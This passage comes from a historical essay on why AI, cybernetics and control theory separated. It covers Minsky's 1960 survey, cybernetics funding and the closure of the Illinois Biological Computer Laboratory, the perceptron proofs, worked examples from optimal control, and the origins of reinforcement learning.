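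Two consecutive papers clearly illustrate the dispute over psychology and neurophysiology. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy pointed out that programmers had worked on problems that require high intelligence in people but had not yet simulated some elementary verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. The next paper in the section, by Ashby, was about habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus.

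Other speakers on the programme represented the other sides of Newell's disputes. Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a trainable network for recognising patterns, and Oliver Selfridge presented Pandemonium, a learning scheme in which many small recognisers compete. The second volume includes McCulloch on nervous nets, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask on physical analogues of concept formation, W. K. Taylor on automatic control by visual signals, and a paper called "Medical diagnosis and cybernetics". Time's *Machines with Experience* reported that psychologists, neurophysiologists and linguists had gathered with mathematicians and physicists. The programme shows that the organisers still saw these fields as one subject, though it doesn't prove that the speakers learned from one another.

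### Minsky's survey and learning from reward

Minsky sent *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the first general survey of the problems of AI as he saw it, to the Proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers in October 1960. He divided the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Newell listed pattern recognition and learning with AI's rivals, but Minsky claimed both for AI and cited McCulloch, Pitts, Ashby, MacKay and Wiener.

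Minsky also took a basic technique, hill-climbing, from the study of feedback. To maximise a measure of success that depends on many settings, a machine varies each setting slightly, detects which variations go with improvement, and shifts the settings accordingly. Minsky referred readers to Wiener's discussion of "informative feedback" and noted that engineers had studied many such systems as "adaptive" or "self-optimizing" servomechanisms.

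He objected that difficult problems seldom have suitable hills. A small change to a program or a proof usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the landscape is mostly flat, and a machine that takes small steps wanders without learning anything. He called this the "mesa phenomenon". He praised Ashby's discussion of search but doubted the value of ultrastability, the process by which the homeostat changed its connections until it settled. It seemed to him little more than searching "until something stops it".

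Minsky's treatment of learning from reward combined the two traditions. A machine tries various responses, and a "Trainer" rewards those it likes. The Trainer need not know how to solve the problem, only how to recognise success or improvement. Suppose the machine turns right with probability p. Each reward for turning right changes p to

qp + (1 − q),

where q is a number between 0 and 1. With q at 0.9, a starting probability of 0.5 rises to 0.55, then 0.595, then about 0.64. A negative signal changes p to qp instead, which lowers it.

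This is the same arithmetic as a simple regulator's. The distance from certainty, 1 − p, shrinks by a tenth each time, from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.405, as an error does when the gain K is 0.1. In general, K equals 1 − q. Since q is between 0 and 1, the gain is always below 1, and p never overshoots. Raising q makes the machine less sensitive to chance but slows its learning, a kind of tradeoff that control engineers knew well.

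Minsky then considered a machine that learns which signals usually come before a reward and begins to reward itself when they appear, so that it no longer has to wait for the Trainer. But he saw that these self-made rewards could produce more self-made rewards, in what he called a "positive symbolic feedback loop", and that something would have to stabilise it. He warned that the machine's values might drift to a state that no longer served it. So in 1960 one of AI's founders was treating stability and feedback in a learning machine as matters for AI.

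Minsky did not expect reward to take the field very far, however. A chess player makes many decisions in a game but receives only one result. Minsky asked how a machine that had made a million decisions could tell which of them deserved the credit, and he thought that many workers on self-organizing systems and random neural nets did not see how urgent this question was. His main example was a learning program by R. M. Friedberg, which wrote short computer programs at random and favoured individual instructions that had appeared in successful ones. It took about 1,000 times longer to succeed than pure chance would have.

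Minsky wanted machines to divide a problem into subgoals and reward success at each, as Newell had proposed for chess. He was "not convinced" that gradual, statistical learning should have a central role, because he thought a more intelligent learner should more often draw a definite conclusion from a single experience. This puts him on AI's side of the dispute over learning and performance, but he reached that position after working through the other side's mathematics, which he expected his readers to follow. Gradual, statistical learning was later more successful in reinforcement learning than his assessment suggested.

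### Departments and the 1971 decision

Newell remembered that through the early 1960s everyone who took a mechanistic approach to the mind knew the others' work and went to the same conferences. They held many different combinations of views on the four disputes. Gradually fewer combinations remained, until someone who wrote symbolic programs could be expected to work on problem-solving, draw on psychology and care more about performance than learning. Newell considered this process "essentially complete by 1965", but could not name an event that completed it.

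Universities made the division harder to reverse when they began creating computer science departments in the mid-1960s. These departments dealt almost entirely with software and left hardware to electrical engineering. AI researchers joined the computer scientists, while the people who worked with continuous systems ended up among the electrical engineers. After that, even students with no opinion about the original disputes would have had little reason to learn the other field's methods, such as feedback for AI students or programs that search for proofs for control students.

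The electrical engineers had their own meetings. Varshney (2018), in *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher*, lists several, including the Allerton Conference and the Conference on Decision and Control, where they met control theorists, information theorists and statisticians but not AI researchers. Varshney relies on Newell for the history of the 1960s, so his account does not independently confirm Newell's. He also quotes stronger evidence from Alan Willsky, a leading researcher on stochastic systems. Willsky wrote in 1982 that there "might be significant payoff from a dialogue" between researchers in AI and in decision and control, which suggests that the two groups were not already in dialogue.

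AI researchers soon returned to recognition. In 1965 Lawrence Roberts published work on a program that recognised solid shapes with flat faces. The program had to divide a scene into parts and build a description of it, which called for the symbolic methods of AI. By the late 1960s laboratories at MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute were combining vision with robot arms and movement. The engineers working on pattern recognition carried on separately, and Newell recalled little controversy between the groups and no real attempt to come together.

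The best-documented exclusion came in 1971 at the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in London, which decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. The decision was limited to those papers because AI researchers were by then working on recognition themselves and wanted to keep that work. Newell mentions no similar decision against cybernetics or control theory, and he thought this one merely reflected a separation that had already taken place.

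The 1956 Dartmouth meeting gave AI its name but probably did not divide the researchers. Some writers do place the separation that early. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, an introduction to Minsky's survey, credits the meeting with distinguishing AI from several related efforts. But Minsky, McCarthy, Ashby and MacKay shared the opening section at Teddington two years later, and in 1960 Minsky was still explaining reward and hill-climbing to engineers as part of AI.

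The two groups separated in the decade after Dartmouth. Newell dated the split to 1965, which could be wrong by several years in either direction, and he had an interest in presenting programs like his own as what divided the field. Still, his date falls between Minsky's survey, which treats the subject as largely one field, and the London decision, by which time AI researchers were policing their field's boundary.

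## Why did cybernetics decline in the United States?

American cyberneticians were still founding institutions while AI researchers were leaving the field. Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy proceedings, opened the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois in January 1958. According to *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008), several conferences on self-organising systems followed, and the American Society for Cybernetics began in 1964. By the late 1970s the laboratory had closed and the society was holding no meetings. Most of the decline therefore happened over about ten years, starting in the late 1960s.

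Writers have attributed the decline of cybernetics to lack of money, Wiener's quarrels, the way universities are organised, disappointing machines, and the spread of cybernetic ideas into other sciences. AI researchers caused the decline only if they took its funding or discredited research that would otherwise have succeeded. The other explanations would hold even if McCarthy had never organised his workshop, although AI was one of the fields that absorbed cybernetic ideas.

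### Wiener's quarrels

After the Second World War, Wiener refused to work for the military. The historian Andrew Pickering, interviewed in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain* (Davenport, 2021), found it hard to think of another cybernetician who did the same. Military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s, so the most famous man in the field did not help raise most of the federal money available. But other cyberneticians could still accept military funding, and von Foerster's laboratory ran largely on military grants.

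Wiener also broke with McCulloch, Pitts and their colleagues around the end of 1951, ending their collaboration just as McCulloch was moving from Chicago to MIT. *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005), a biography by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, traces the break to Wiener's wife, who told him that young men in McCulloch's group had seduced the Wieners' daughter. The biographers consider the accusation false.

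The break between Wiener and McCulloch came too early to explain a decline that started in the late 1960s, and it did not stop newcomers from learning from both sides. Before opening his laboratory, von Foerster spent a sabbatical studying with McCulloch at MIT and then with Wiener's old collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth in Mexico.

### ARPA's money and the charge of defunding

AI's main funder was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the American government created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy credited the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider with much of this support. Around 1960 Licklider sat on an Air Force advisory board, where he argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA offered to set up and fund an office for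 that science if he would run it. He started in October 1962 with about $11 million for computing and behavioural science together, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an online history of AI.

Licklider's office hardly consulted the scientific establishment, and McCarthy thought AI would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and electrical engineers. He also wrote that ARPA's money was new. If so, AI researchers did not get it at the expense of cyberneticians. Licklider was not hostile to cybernetics either, and had been a guest at the 1950 Macy conference.

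A much harsher account in circulation holds that by the mid-1960s the proponents of symbolic AI had gained control of national funding and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". The neuroscientist Peter Cariani wrote this in "On the Importance of Being Emergent", a 2010 review in *Constructivist Foundations* of the essay collection *Emergence and Embodiment* (Duke University Press). He added that the cuts effectively liquidated work on self-organising systems, neural networks, evolutionary programming and bionics for several decades. The review covers this history in a few sentences. Cariani cited two histories for the preceding sentence, about the Dartmouth meeting, but no source for the claim about defunding. He described himself as a witness only of the later quarrels among cyberneticians.

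AI researchers did have friends at ARPA, and the National Academies report that most federal support for AI came from ARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. But the charge is true only if AI researchers also controlled the agencies that paid for cybernetics and had cut its funds by about 1965. The Illinois laboratory's grants are a good test of this, because Umpleby, who took his doctorate there, calls the laboratory the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s and early 1970s.

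### The Biological Computer Laboratory, 1958 to 1976

Von Foerster ran the laboratory as a division of the electrical engineering department. He brought in Ashby, who became a professor there in 1961, as well as the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, the Swedish logician Lars Löfgren and the philosopher Gotthard Günther. Their early work was close to engineering. Hutchinson describes several of the machines in *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*. Paul Weston, a graduate student, built the "numa-rete", an array of photocells that counted the objects placed on it, whatever their shape. Murray Babcock built an "artificial ear", which used banks of filters to analyse the frequencies in a sound simultaneously. Both were among the earliest parallel computers.

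Müller (2000), in *A Brief History of the BCL*, lists the 25 grants and contracts that supported the laboratory. His dates give these numbers in force on 1 July of each year:

| Year | 1958 | 1960 | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1968 | 1970 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in force | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The number of grants rose during the years when AI researchers were supposedly cutting off funding for cybernetics. Müller doesn't give the amounts, however, and seven small grants could be worth less than two large ones. The Air Force provided 15 of the 25 grants, including one called "Cybernetics Research" that ran from April 1966 to March 1969. The Navy and the Army provided one each. None came from ARPA, so Licklider's office there had no grants to withdraw.

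Parts of the government still supported cybernetics in the mid-1960s. Umpleby recalls that some officials feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union, like the "missile gap" of the 1960 election. The founders of the American Society for Cybernetics included people from the Central Intelligence Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) helped the society start a journal.

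The laboratory's funding fell after 1968, and both Müller and Umpleby blame the Mansfield Amendment. Congress passed it in November 1969, during student protests against the Vietnam War and military research on campus. The amendment, as quoted in the Portal Wiki, required military research to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", which von Foerster's projects lacked. One Air Force grant at the time funded Günther's work on a mathematical system for decision-making machines, and an earlier one had paid for his studies of many-valued logic.

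The Air Force still gave the laboratory a new two-year grant in October 1970, almost a year after the amendment became law. The grant was for "Direct Access Intelligence Systems", which people would query in ordinary language. This last military funding ran out in September 1972, and the laboratory then had no outside grant for 11 months.

AI researchers depended on the same Defense Department and suffered too. According to Technology's Stories, ARPA began to cut AI funding at the start of the 1970s because the field's pioneers had made promises they could not keep. But AI was better placed to survive a test of military relevance. Licklider had set up his office to support command and control, and his successors kept treating AI as relevant to defence. Von Foerster had to argue that projects in philosophy and experimental education were relevant too, and Hutchinson reports that his Pentagon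 sponsors became hard to convince.

Von Foerster also sought funding from civilian agencies. His last large proposal to the NSF described a system that would let citizens work on social problems together through computers. Müller quotes some of the anonymous reviews of the laboratory's late proposals. One reviewer, writing in 1972, knew the projects of Terry Winograd and Seymour Papert at MIT and found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". This is the best evidence for Cariani's charge, since the reviewer may well have been an AI researcher. But two other reviewers, a specialist in the physiology of perception and apparently a social scientist, were also unconvinced. The laboratory had already lost most of its grants by 1972, so the review may have helped to prevent a rescue but did not cause the original loss.

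The laboratory's teaching also caused trouble. Students in von Foerster's course on heuristics, the study of how people and machines solve problems, produced *The Whole University Catalogue*. Parents' groups complained of obscenity and its treatment of drugs, and von Foerster had to defend himself at a hearing. His final grant, from the POINT Foundation in San Francisco, paid for a course and a book called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. He asked to retire in June 1974. *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013) describes the laboratory shutting down in the summer of 1975, when von Foerster's wife compared him to an amputee. The last doctoral students had to leave by 1976.

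The defunding charge is wrong about this laboratory, at least on the date and the agencies. It is more plausible that competition from AI contributed to the decline of cybernetics, without anyone having set out to destroy the field. Cybernetics never had a funder like Licklider, and a student choosing a field in 1965 could see large new laboratories in AI and only small ones in cybernetics.

### What the machines could do

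Some cyberneticians doubted the field's machines from the start. Müller recounts that when Ashby presented the homeostat in 1952, Bigelow replied that it might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". The machines of the 1960s were more sophisticated, but most could do only one job. Weston's numa-rete counted objects and Babcock's artificial ear analysed sound, but either man would have had to build a new machine to do the other's task. A programmer, by contrast, could use the same computer for unrelated problems. The BCL's sponsors had also funded its machines for a decade, and the military had used none of them.

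AI researchers contributed to this disappointment most directly in the controversy over the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's trainable pattern recogniser. Rosenblatt had made ambitious predictions for such machines, but in *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind has severe limits.

Each perceptron in their proofs has a grid of points that can be lit or dark, and a set of detectors that each take input from some of the points. It multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by changing the weights after mistakes, so it uses feedback.

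Suppose that the grid has only two points, with a detector for each, and that the machine should answer "yes" when exactly one point is lit. Call the weights a and b. The machine has to satisfy four conditions:

- With only the first point lit, a must be greater than θ.
- With only the second lit, b must be greater than θ.
- With neither lit, the total is 0, so θ cannot be negative.
- With both lit, a + b must not be greater than θ.

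The first two conditions make a + b greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so a + b is greater than θ, which breaks the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

A detector that looks at both points at once would solve this problem, but Minsky and Papert showed that this remedy becomes impractical on larger grids. One example is telling whether the number of lit points on a grid of n points is odd. If no detector looks at more than k points, the machine's average total over all patterns with m lit points is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For the machine to answer correctly, this polynomial must be above the threshold when m is odd and at or below it when m is even. It therefore has to cross the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n, which requires a degree of at least n. So at least one detector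 has to look at the whole grid, and that detector could do the task alone. They also proved that the number of points per detector needed to tell whether a figure is all in one piece grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

These theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with more layers have the same limits, and three of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can solve the two-point problem: one computes "A or B", another computes "A and B", and the third fires when the first fires and the second does not. But in 1969 nobody had a good general method for training networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert judged intuitively that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Later researchers rejected it, when neural networks returned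 in the 1980s.

The theorems did not cover every cybernetic machine with many simple parts either. The numa-rete had been counting irregular objects since about 1961, and any machine that counts objects can tell one piece from two. The numa-rete's circuits were connected in a network and could each hold one of two states, whereas a perceptron of the kind in the book only adds up its detectors' outputs once.

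*Perceptrons* is a case of AI researchers discouraging work that later proved valuable, so it supports part of Cariani's complaint. But Newell thought that nets of on-or-off neurons had almost died out by the mid-1960s, before the book was published. Minsky and Papert had discussed their results with colleagues by then, but those discussions can hardly have caused the whole decline. The book also concerned only one family of machines. It gave the Air Force no reason to stop funding Günther's logic or the laboratory's work on language, and none of the 1972 objections that Müller reports concerns perceptrons.

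### No department to inherit

In Davenport's interview, Pickering gives the more mundane explanation that a second generation of cyberneticians had no jobs and no obvious sources of funding. He was thinking mainly of Britain, where the leading figures were amateurs in the sense that no institution held them to account. He thinks this made their work more imaginative but left them without successors.

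American cyberneticians mostly held professorships in other subjects. Umpleby writes that the few cybernetics programmes on American campuses usually closed when their founders retired or died. The Illinois laboratory fits this pattern. In its first decade it had almost no teaching duties and no curriculum of its own, and it paid its students out of research grants. This gave von Foerster great freedom while the grants lasted, but it also meant that when he left, the university did not need a new director to keep a degree course running. According to an interviewer whom Müller cites, nobody at the university remembered the laboratory ten years after it closed.

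The laboratory trained a second generation of researchers. Its publications have just over 100 authors, and Umpleby went on to George Washington University. But its graduates had to make careers in other departments, where they trained students in those departments' subjects. The field also lost its founders when Wiener died in 1964, McCulloch and Pitts in 1969, and Ashby in 1972. Cybernetics was not established enough as a discipline to appoint successors to their chairs.

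AI might have declined in the same way, since it too depended on a few founders and one main patron. It survived partly because the new computer science departments employed its researchers. Those departments were needed whether or not AI succeeded, because they taught programming to large numbers of students. Cybernetics had no comparable subject to support it. This explanation does not depend on AI researchers having undermined cybernetics, and it fits the American dates better than an explanation based on Wiener's quarrels.

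Umpleby doubts that cybernetics was ever a unified field. He suggests that the participants in the Macy conferences stayed in their home disciplines and never agreed on fundamentals. Margaret Mead had hoped that cybernetics would become a common language for research across disciplines. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she told the first conference of the American Society for Cybernetics in the late 1960s.

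### The turn to the observer

In the same talk, Mead proposed that cyberneticians apply their knowledge of communication to how they communicated with one another. Von Foerster turned a similar idea into a programme. He distinguished the cybernetics of "observed systems" from that of "observing systems", and at a meeting of the society in 1974 he called the latter second-order cybernetics. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, he wrote that a cybernetician who enters his own field of study has to account for his own activity.

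For example, a researcher studying a thermostat in the older cybernetics stands outside the system and asks whether the room settles at the right temperature. In second-order cybernetics, the researcher also asks who decided what the right temperature was, why they chose to measure temperature at all, and how the person studying the room affects what happens in it. Pask described this as the difference between the purpose of a model and the purpose of the modeller.

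The idea grew partly out of biology. In the 1960s von Foerster invited the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana to Illinois. Maturana had earlier worked at MIT, where he got on badly with Minsky's laboratory. Maturana and his student Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, which defines a living thing as a system that keeps producing its own parts. On this view, an organism's knowledge depends on how the organism is built, and this applies to scientists too.

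These questions are serious, since anyone who designs a regulator has to choose its goal. But second-order cybernetics gave control engineers no new mathematics for working out whether a loop will be stable, how fast it will respond or how large an error it will leave. Its readers were in other fields. Müller traces von Foerster's later influence to family therapists in Palo Alto, then to management consultants and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

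In the early 1970s, officers of the American Society for Cybernetics quarrelled with the publisher of its *Journal of Cybernetics*, and an arbitrator found for the publisher. The journal continued without the society and published mainly engineering, while the society's members were increasingly interested in biology and social science. For a few years there was also a rival American Cybernetics Association in Philadelphia. After the two reunited, the society usually had fewer than 400 members. At a 1987 conference in St. Gallen, Switzerland, its members decided to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics, and Umpleby reports that membership fell to about 100.

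In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, Pickering (2025) told the Cybernetics Society in Britain that the field had become a "backwater", and he blamed cyberneticians themselves. He argued that since the 1970s they had given up robots, brain models and other machines for human topics such as management, conversation and ethics, and so lost what had once attracted people to the field. Pickering was recommending his own programme instead, but the American cybernetics society's membership figures support him.

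Second-order cybernetics is a better explanation for the field's failure to recover than for its decline. Von Foerster named it in 1974, after his laboratory had lost its military funding. But the interests that led to it had been growing since the mid-1960s, and they had already made his work less appealing to engineers and the Pentagon. AI researchers had little to do with this, except as part of the mainstream that Maturana and von Foerster were reacting against.

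### Dissolved into other sciences

The statistician Cosma Shalizi offered a less gloomy explanation in an online notebook entry drafted in the 1990s. He called cybernetics "a science which seems to have dissolved into the others", and thought it had little left to do after spreading perhaps a dozen useful ideas and pieces of mathematics. If cybernetics is the study of all possible machines, it is the same as the theory of dynamics or of computation. If it is the study of communication and control, the difficulty is that animals, machines and societies control things by quite different mechanisms. They share only very general features, such as the need for an information channel, which Shalizi believed specialists already knew about.

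He gave the example of *Spikes*, a book by Fred Rieke and colleagues on how neurons encode information. He suggested that reviewers in the heyday of cybernetics would have praised it as a masterpiece of biological cybernetics, but by the 1990s it was simply good neuroscience that used some tools from information theory.

Histories of the field describe AI as one of several successors to cybernetics. Umpleby traces one line from Turing and von Neumann to computer science and AI, another from Wiener to electrical engineering, a third from McCulloch to second-order cybernetics, and a fourth from Bateson and Mead to the social sciences. Hutchinson writes that cybernetics was already dissolving before the Mansfield Amendment, as money went to AI, robotics, computer science and cognitive science, where cybernetic ideas had more immediate uses.

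The absorption of cybernetics into other sciences explains why the name disappeared better than it explains why the Illinois laboratory closed, since the laboratory needed grants whatever happened to its ideas. This explanation also assumes that the other sciences absorbed the right ideas. Umpleby doubts this, because researchers on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico reinvented some of the key ideas and rarely refer to the earlier work. Shalizi came to doubt it too. On 6 August 2021 he added a note calling his old entry "a little harsh". He now thought he had been too optimistic in believing that people had absorbed ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel wherever those ideas were useful.

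## Where did control theory go, and how did feedback return to AI?

Control theory thrived as cybernetics declined. In *Control*, Åström and Kumar (2014) call the years from 1960 to 2000 the golden age of their own field, though they admit that theory ran so far ahead of practice that some engineers complained of a gap. Cybernetics never had enough theorists or engineers to prompt that complaint, and von Foerster's laboratory had closed before 1980.

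### A profession with its own institutions

In 1954 the Institute of Radio Engineers, which later published Minsky's survey of AI in its proceedings, formed a professional group on automatic control and started a journal for it. In September 1956, a few weeks after the Dartmouth project ended, control engineers met at a conference in Heidelberg. Delegates from 19 countries agreed that year on how to run an International Federation of Automatic Control. Åström and Kumar date the federation to 1956 and Bissell to 1957. It held its first congress in Moscow in 1960, and the journal *Automatica* followed in 1962. By 1960 more than 60 books on control had appeared, and nearly every engineering school taught it.

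Missile and space programs funded much of this work, and industry wanted control systems too. In 1959 a digital computer began supervising control loops at a Texaco refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. So control engineers were already moving away from the analog feedback that McCarthy later complained about.

### From stability to the best action

The new customers also changed the problem engineers had to solve. Before the war, engineers had mainly asked whether a feedback system would be stable. Bissell explains that missile engineers could write accurate equations for their vehicles and wanted the quickest path or the one that used the least fuel. Many controllers might be stable, and engineers now had to find the best one, which is the subject of optimal control.

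Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, published a general method called dynamic programming in the 1950s. If a plan is the best one, the part that remains after the first step must be the best plan from the state that step leads to. An engineer can therefore start at the end and work backwards, calculating the lowest possible remaining cost from every state. The drawback is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". A system with ten variables, each with ten possible values, has ten billion states.

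In Moscow, Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues approached the problem from the calculus of variations. Their principle gives each part of the system's state a weight, which measures how much a small change in that part now would add to the total to be minimised. The weights are calculated backwards in time. At each moment, the best input minimises the immediate addition to the total plus the weighted effect on the state.

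Rudolf Kalman gave engineers a common way to write control problems. His state-space approach describes a system by a list of variables and a rule for how they change, which makes it easy to handle many inputs and outputs. Around 1960 he also published the linear quadratic regulator, the best controller for a system with linear equations and quadratic penalties, and the Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state from noisy measurements.

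### A regulator worked out exactly

A one-variable case of Kalman's regulator can be solved with only school algebra. Let x be an error and u the correction at each step, so that the next error is x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², because both errors and effort are undesirable. The problem is to choose corrections that minimize the total penalty over all future steps.

Doubling the error and every correction would multiply all the costs by four, so it is reasonable to guess that the lowest possible total is Px² for some number P. Bellman's observation then says that

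Px² = the smallest value, over all choices of u, of x² + u² + P(x + u)².

The rest takes four steps:

1. The slope of the right-hand side with respect to u is 2u + 2P(x + u). Setting it to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P).
2. This correction leaves a next error of x/(1 + P), and the right-hand side becomes x² + Px²/(1 + P).
3. So P = 1 + P/(1 + P). Multiplying through by 1 + P gives P² = P + 1.
4. The positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, and the best correction is u = −0.618x.

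This is the simple regulator from the early 1950s with its gain K set to 0.618. Any K between 0 and 2 makes the error die away, so the choice among them depends on total cost. Starting from an error of 10, the best gain, 0.618, produces successive errors of 10, 3.82, 1.46 and 0.56 and a total cost of 161.8. A gain of 0.5 raises the total to 166.7. A gain of 1 removes the error in a single step but raises the total to 200, because the cost of such a large correction is high.

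The same number appears in a prediction problem. Suppose a quantity drifts at random, with a variance of 1 per step, and an observer measures it at each step with an error whose variance is also 1. Let P be the variance of the observer's forecast just before a measurement. The Kalman filter moves the forecast by P/(1 + P) of the difference between measurement and forecast, and P again equals 1 + P/(1 + P). The observer should therefore correct the forecast by 0.618 of that difference. Kalman presented this correspondence between control and estimation at the 1960 Moscow congress, in a paper Bissell considers the most remarkable one there. Wiener had studied prediction and feedback side by side during the war, and Kalman showed that for linear systems they lead to the same equation.

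### What control engineers thought of cybernetics

Writing in 2014, Åström and Kumar give cybernetics about a paragraph. They write that it caught the public's imagination but "eventually fell into disrepute", and suggest this may be because it promised too much and produced no significant research. The passage shows how two eminent engineers look back on cybernetics, but it is weak evidence that their predecessors avoided the word "cybernetics" as McCarthy did.

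Some control engineers were happy to use the word "cybernetics." The rocket engineer Hsue-shen Tsien titled his 1954 textbook *Engineering Cybernetics*, and Åström and Kumar credit him with anticipating much of what control engineers did next. The control department at the Norwegian Institute of Technology was named Teknisk Kybernetikk. Engineers also kept Wiener's mathematics. In 1957 George Newton, Leonard Gould and James Kaiser used his theory of prediction to design control systems that minimized average squared error.

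Most control engineers were probably indifferent to cybernetics rather than hostile to it. Their field was older than Wiener's, so unlike McCarthy, they did not need a new name to set it apart.

### Samuel, Bellman and the neglect of trial and error

Feedback returned to AI mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices using the numerical rewards that follow them. Reinforcement learning combined the mathematics of long-term consequences from optimal control with the idea of trial and error from the study of animal learning. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated that idea in 1911 as the law of effect, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort.

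AI researchers took up trial-and-error learning early and then mostly dropped it. Barto, who helped revive the subject, gives the example of Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark in his memoir *Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In 1954 they simulated a neural network that learned from reward, but their next paper, a year later, was entirely about classifying patterns. Minsky discussed learning from reward at length in his survey, but it remained a minor topic in AI for decades.

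Barto thinks that many researchers believed they were studying trial and error when they were studying error correction. In error correction, a teacher supplies the right answer and the machine reduces the difference between that answer and its own. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned this way. In trial and error, the machine receives only an evaluation of what it did, which gives it less information. In the worked problem, a regulator that measures an error of +10 can determine which way to push. If it received only a penalty of 100, it would have to try both directions and remember what happened, because an error of −10 would bring the same penalty.

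Arthur Samuel's draughts program was an exception, and Barto found it closer to control theory than anyone had noticed. Samuel adjusted the score of a position towards the scores of later positions that the program predicted. Bellman calculated the cost of a state from the costs of the states that follow it. These are essentially the same operation, and both men were working in the 1950s. Barto and his colleagues have found no reference to Bellman in Samuel's publications, or to Samuel in Bellman's. Barto finds it more plausible that early AI researchers had too little contact with control engineers and operations researchers than that the connection was too obscure to see at the time, though it may have been.

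RAND employed Bellman and also issued Newell and Simon's paper on the Logic Theorist, so distance was not the obstacle. People who knew both subjects tended to underrate the link between them. Barto recalls that AI researchers regarded dynamic programming as a recursive way of writing breadth-first search, which examines every option at one depth before going deeper. That description omits the main advantage of dynamic programming, which is that it saves the result for each state and reuses it. Its relevance to learning was also hard to see, because it works backwards from the end of a problem, whereas a learner's experience runs forwards.

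Engineers showed more interest. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "reinforcement learning" to papers from 1965 and 1966 on adaptive control and pattern recognition. AI researchers eventually adopted the term, which came from the cybernetics side of the split.

### Klopf and the hedonistic neuron

The revival began with a report for the Air Force, *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972), which proposed that each neuron in the brain is a hedonist. If excitation arrives within about a second after a neuron fires, the neuron strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active when it fired. Earlier designs had usually relied on a special reward signal from a teacher, but in Klopf's scheme any excitation can serve as a reward, including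 the output of other neurons.

Klopf evidently did not recognise the split that Newell considered complete by 1965. In the report's "Cybernetics" section, he divides "cybernetic research" into neural nets and heuristic programming, and puts Newell, Shaw and Simon in the second group. He names Wiener and Ashby as influences on both groups.

Klopf also criticized cybernetics. Ashby's homeostat and similar machines kept some quantity within limits, and many biologists thought this steadiness, or homeostasis, was the main aim of living things. Klopf replied that animals try to maximize something, and pursue steadiness only because they need it to do so. Andrew Barto summarized Klopf's objection as "that's just not what intelligence is about" when he and Richard Sutton were interviewed for *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* in Communications of the ACM.

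The contrast is less sharp mathematically. The regulator above holds x near zero by maximising −(x² + u²), and any regulator of that kind is a maximiser. The converse fails, because a designer may be able to say what counts as success without knowing which states to hold the machine to. Someone building a two-legged robot can specify that it should move forward without falling, but may not know what path each limb should follow. The homeostat could not represent a goal like this, because Ashby had to decide in advance where its magnets should rest.

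Klopf thought that machine learning research had shrunk to pattern recognition, and he persuaded the Air Force to fund a project on his hypothesis at the University of Massachusetts. Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher in the late 1970s. Sutton had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and written to him, and Klopf suggested that he apply to Massachusetts as a graduate student. Their group belonged to the Cybernetics Center for Systems Neuroscience, which Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli had founded. Barto and Sutton published early results in *Biological Cybernetics* and in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*. This part of AI therefore restarted at a center and in journals that still used the word "cybernetics", which McCarthy had avoided. The Air Force, which had let von Foerster's grants run out in 1972, was again funding this kind of research.

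In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson applied their ideas to balancing a pole on a cart, a task that Donald Michie and Roger Chambers had given to a learning program in 1968. The program's only feedback was a penalty when an attempt failed. One part of the program chose the pushes, while another learned to predict the penalty. When the predicted penalty decreased or increased, the program treated the change as an immediate reward or punishment for the latest push, so it could learn before the pole fell. Sutton called this method of prediction temporal-difference learning.

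Chris Watkins fully connected trial-and-error learning to Bellman's mathematics in 1989, with a method called Q-learning. Joining the two lines of research had taken 30 years, counting from Samuel's 1959 paper on draughts.

### The same problem without a model

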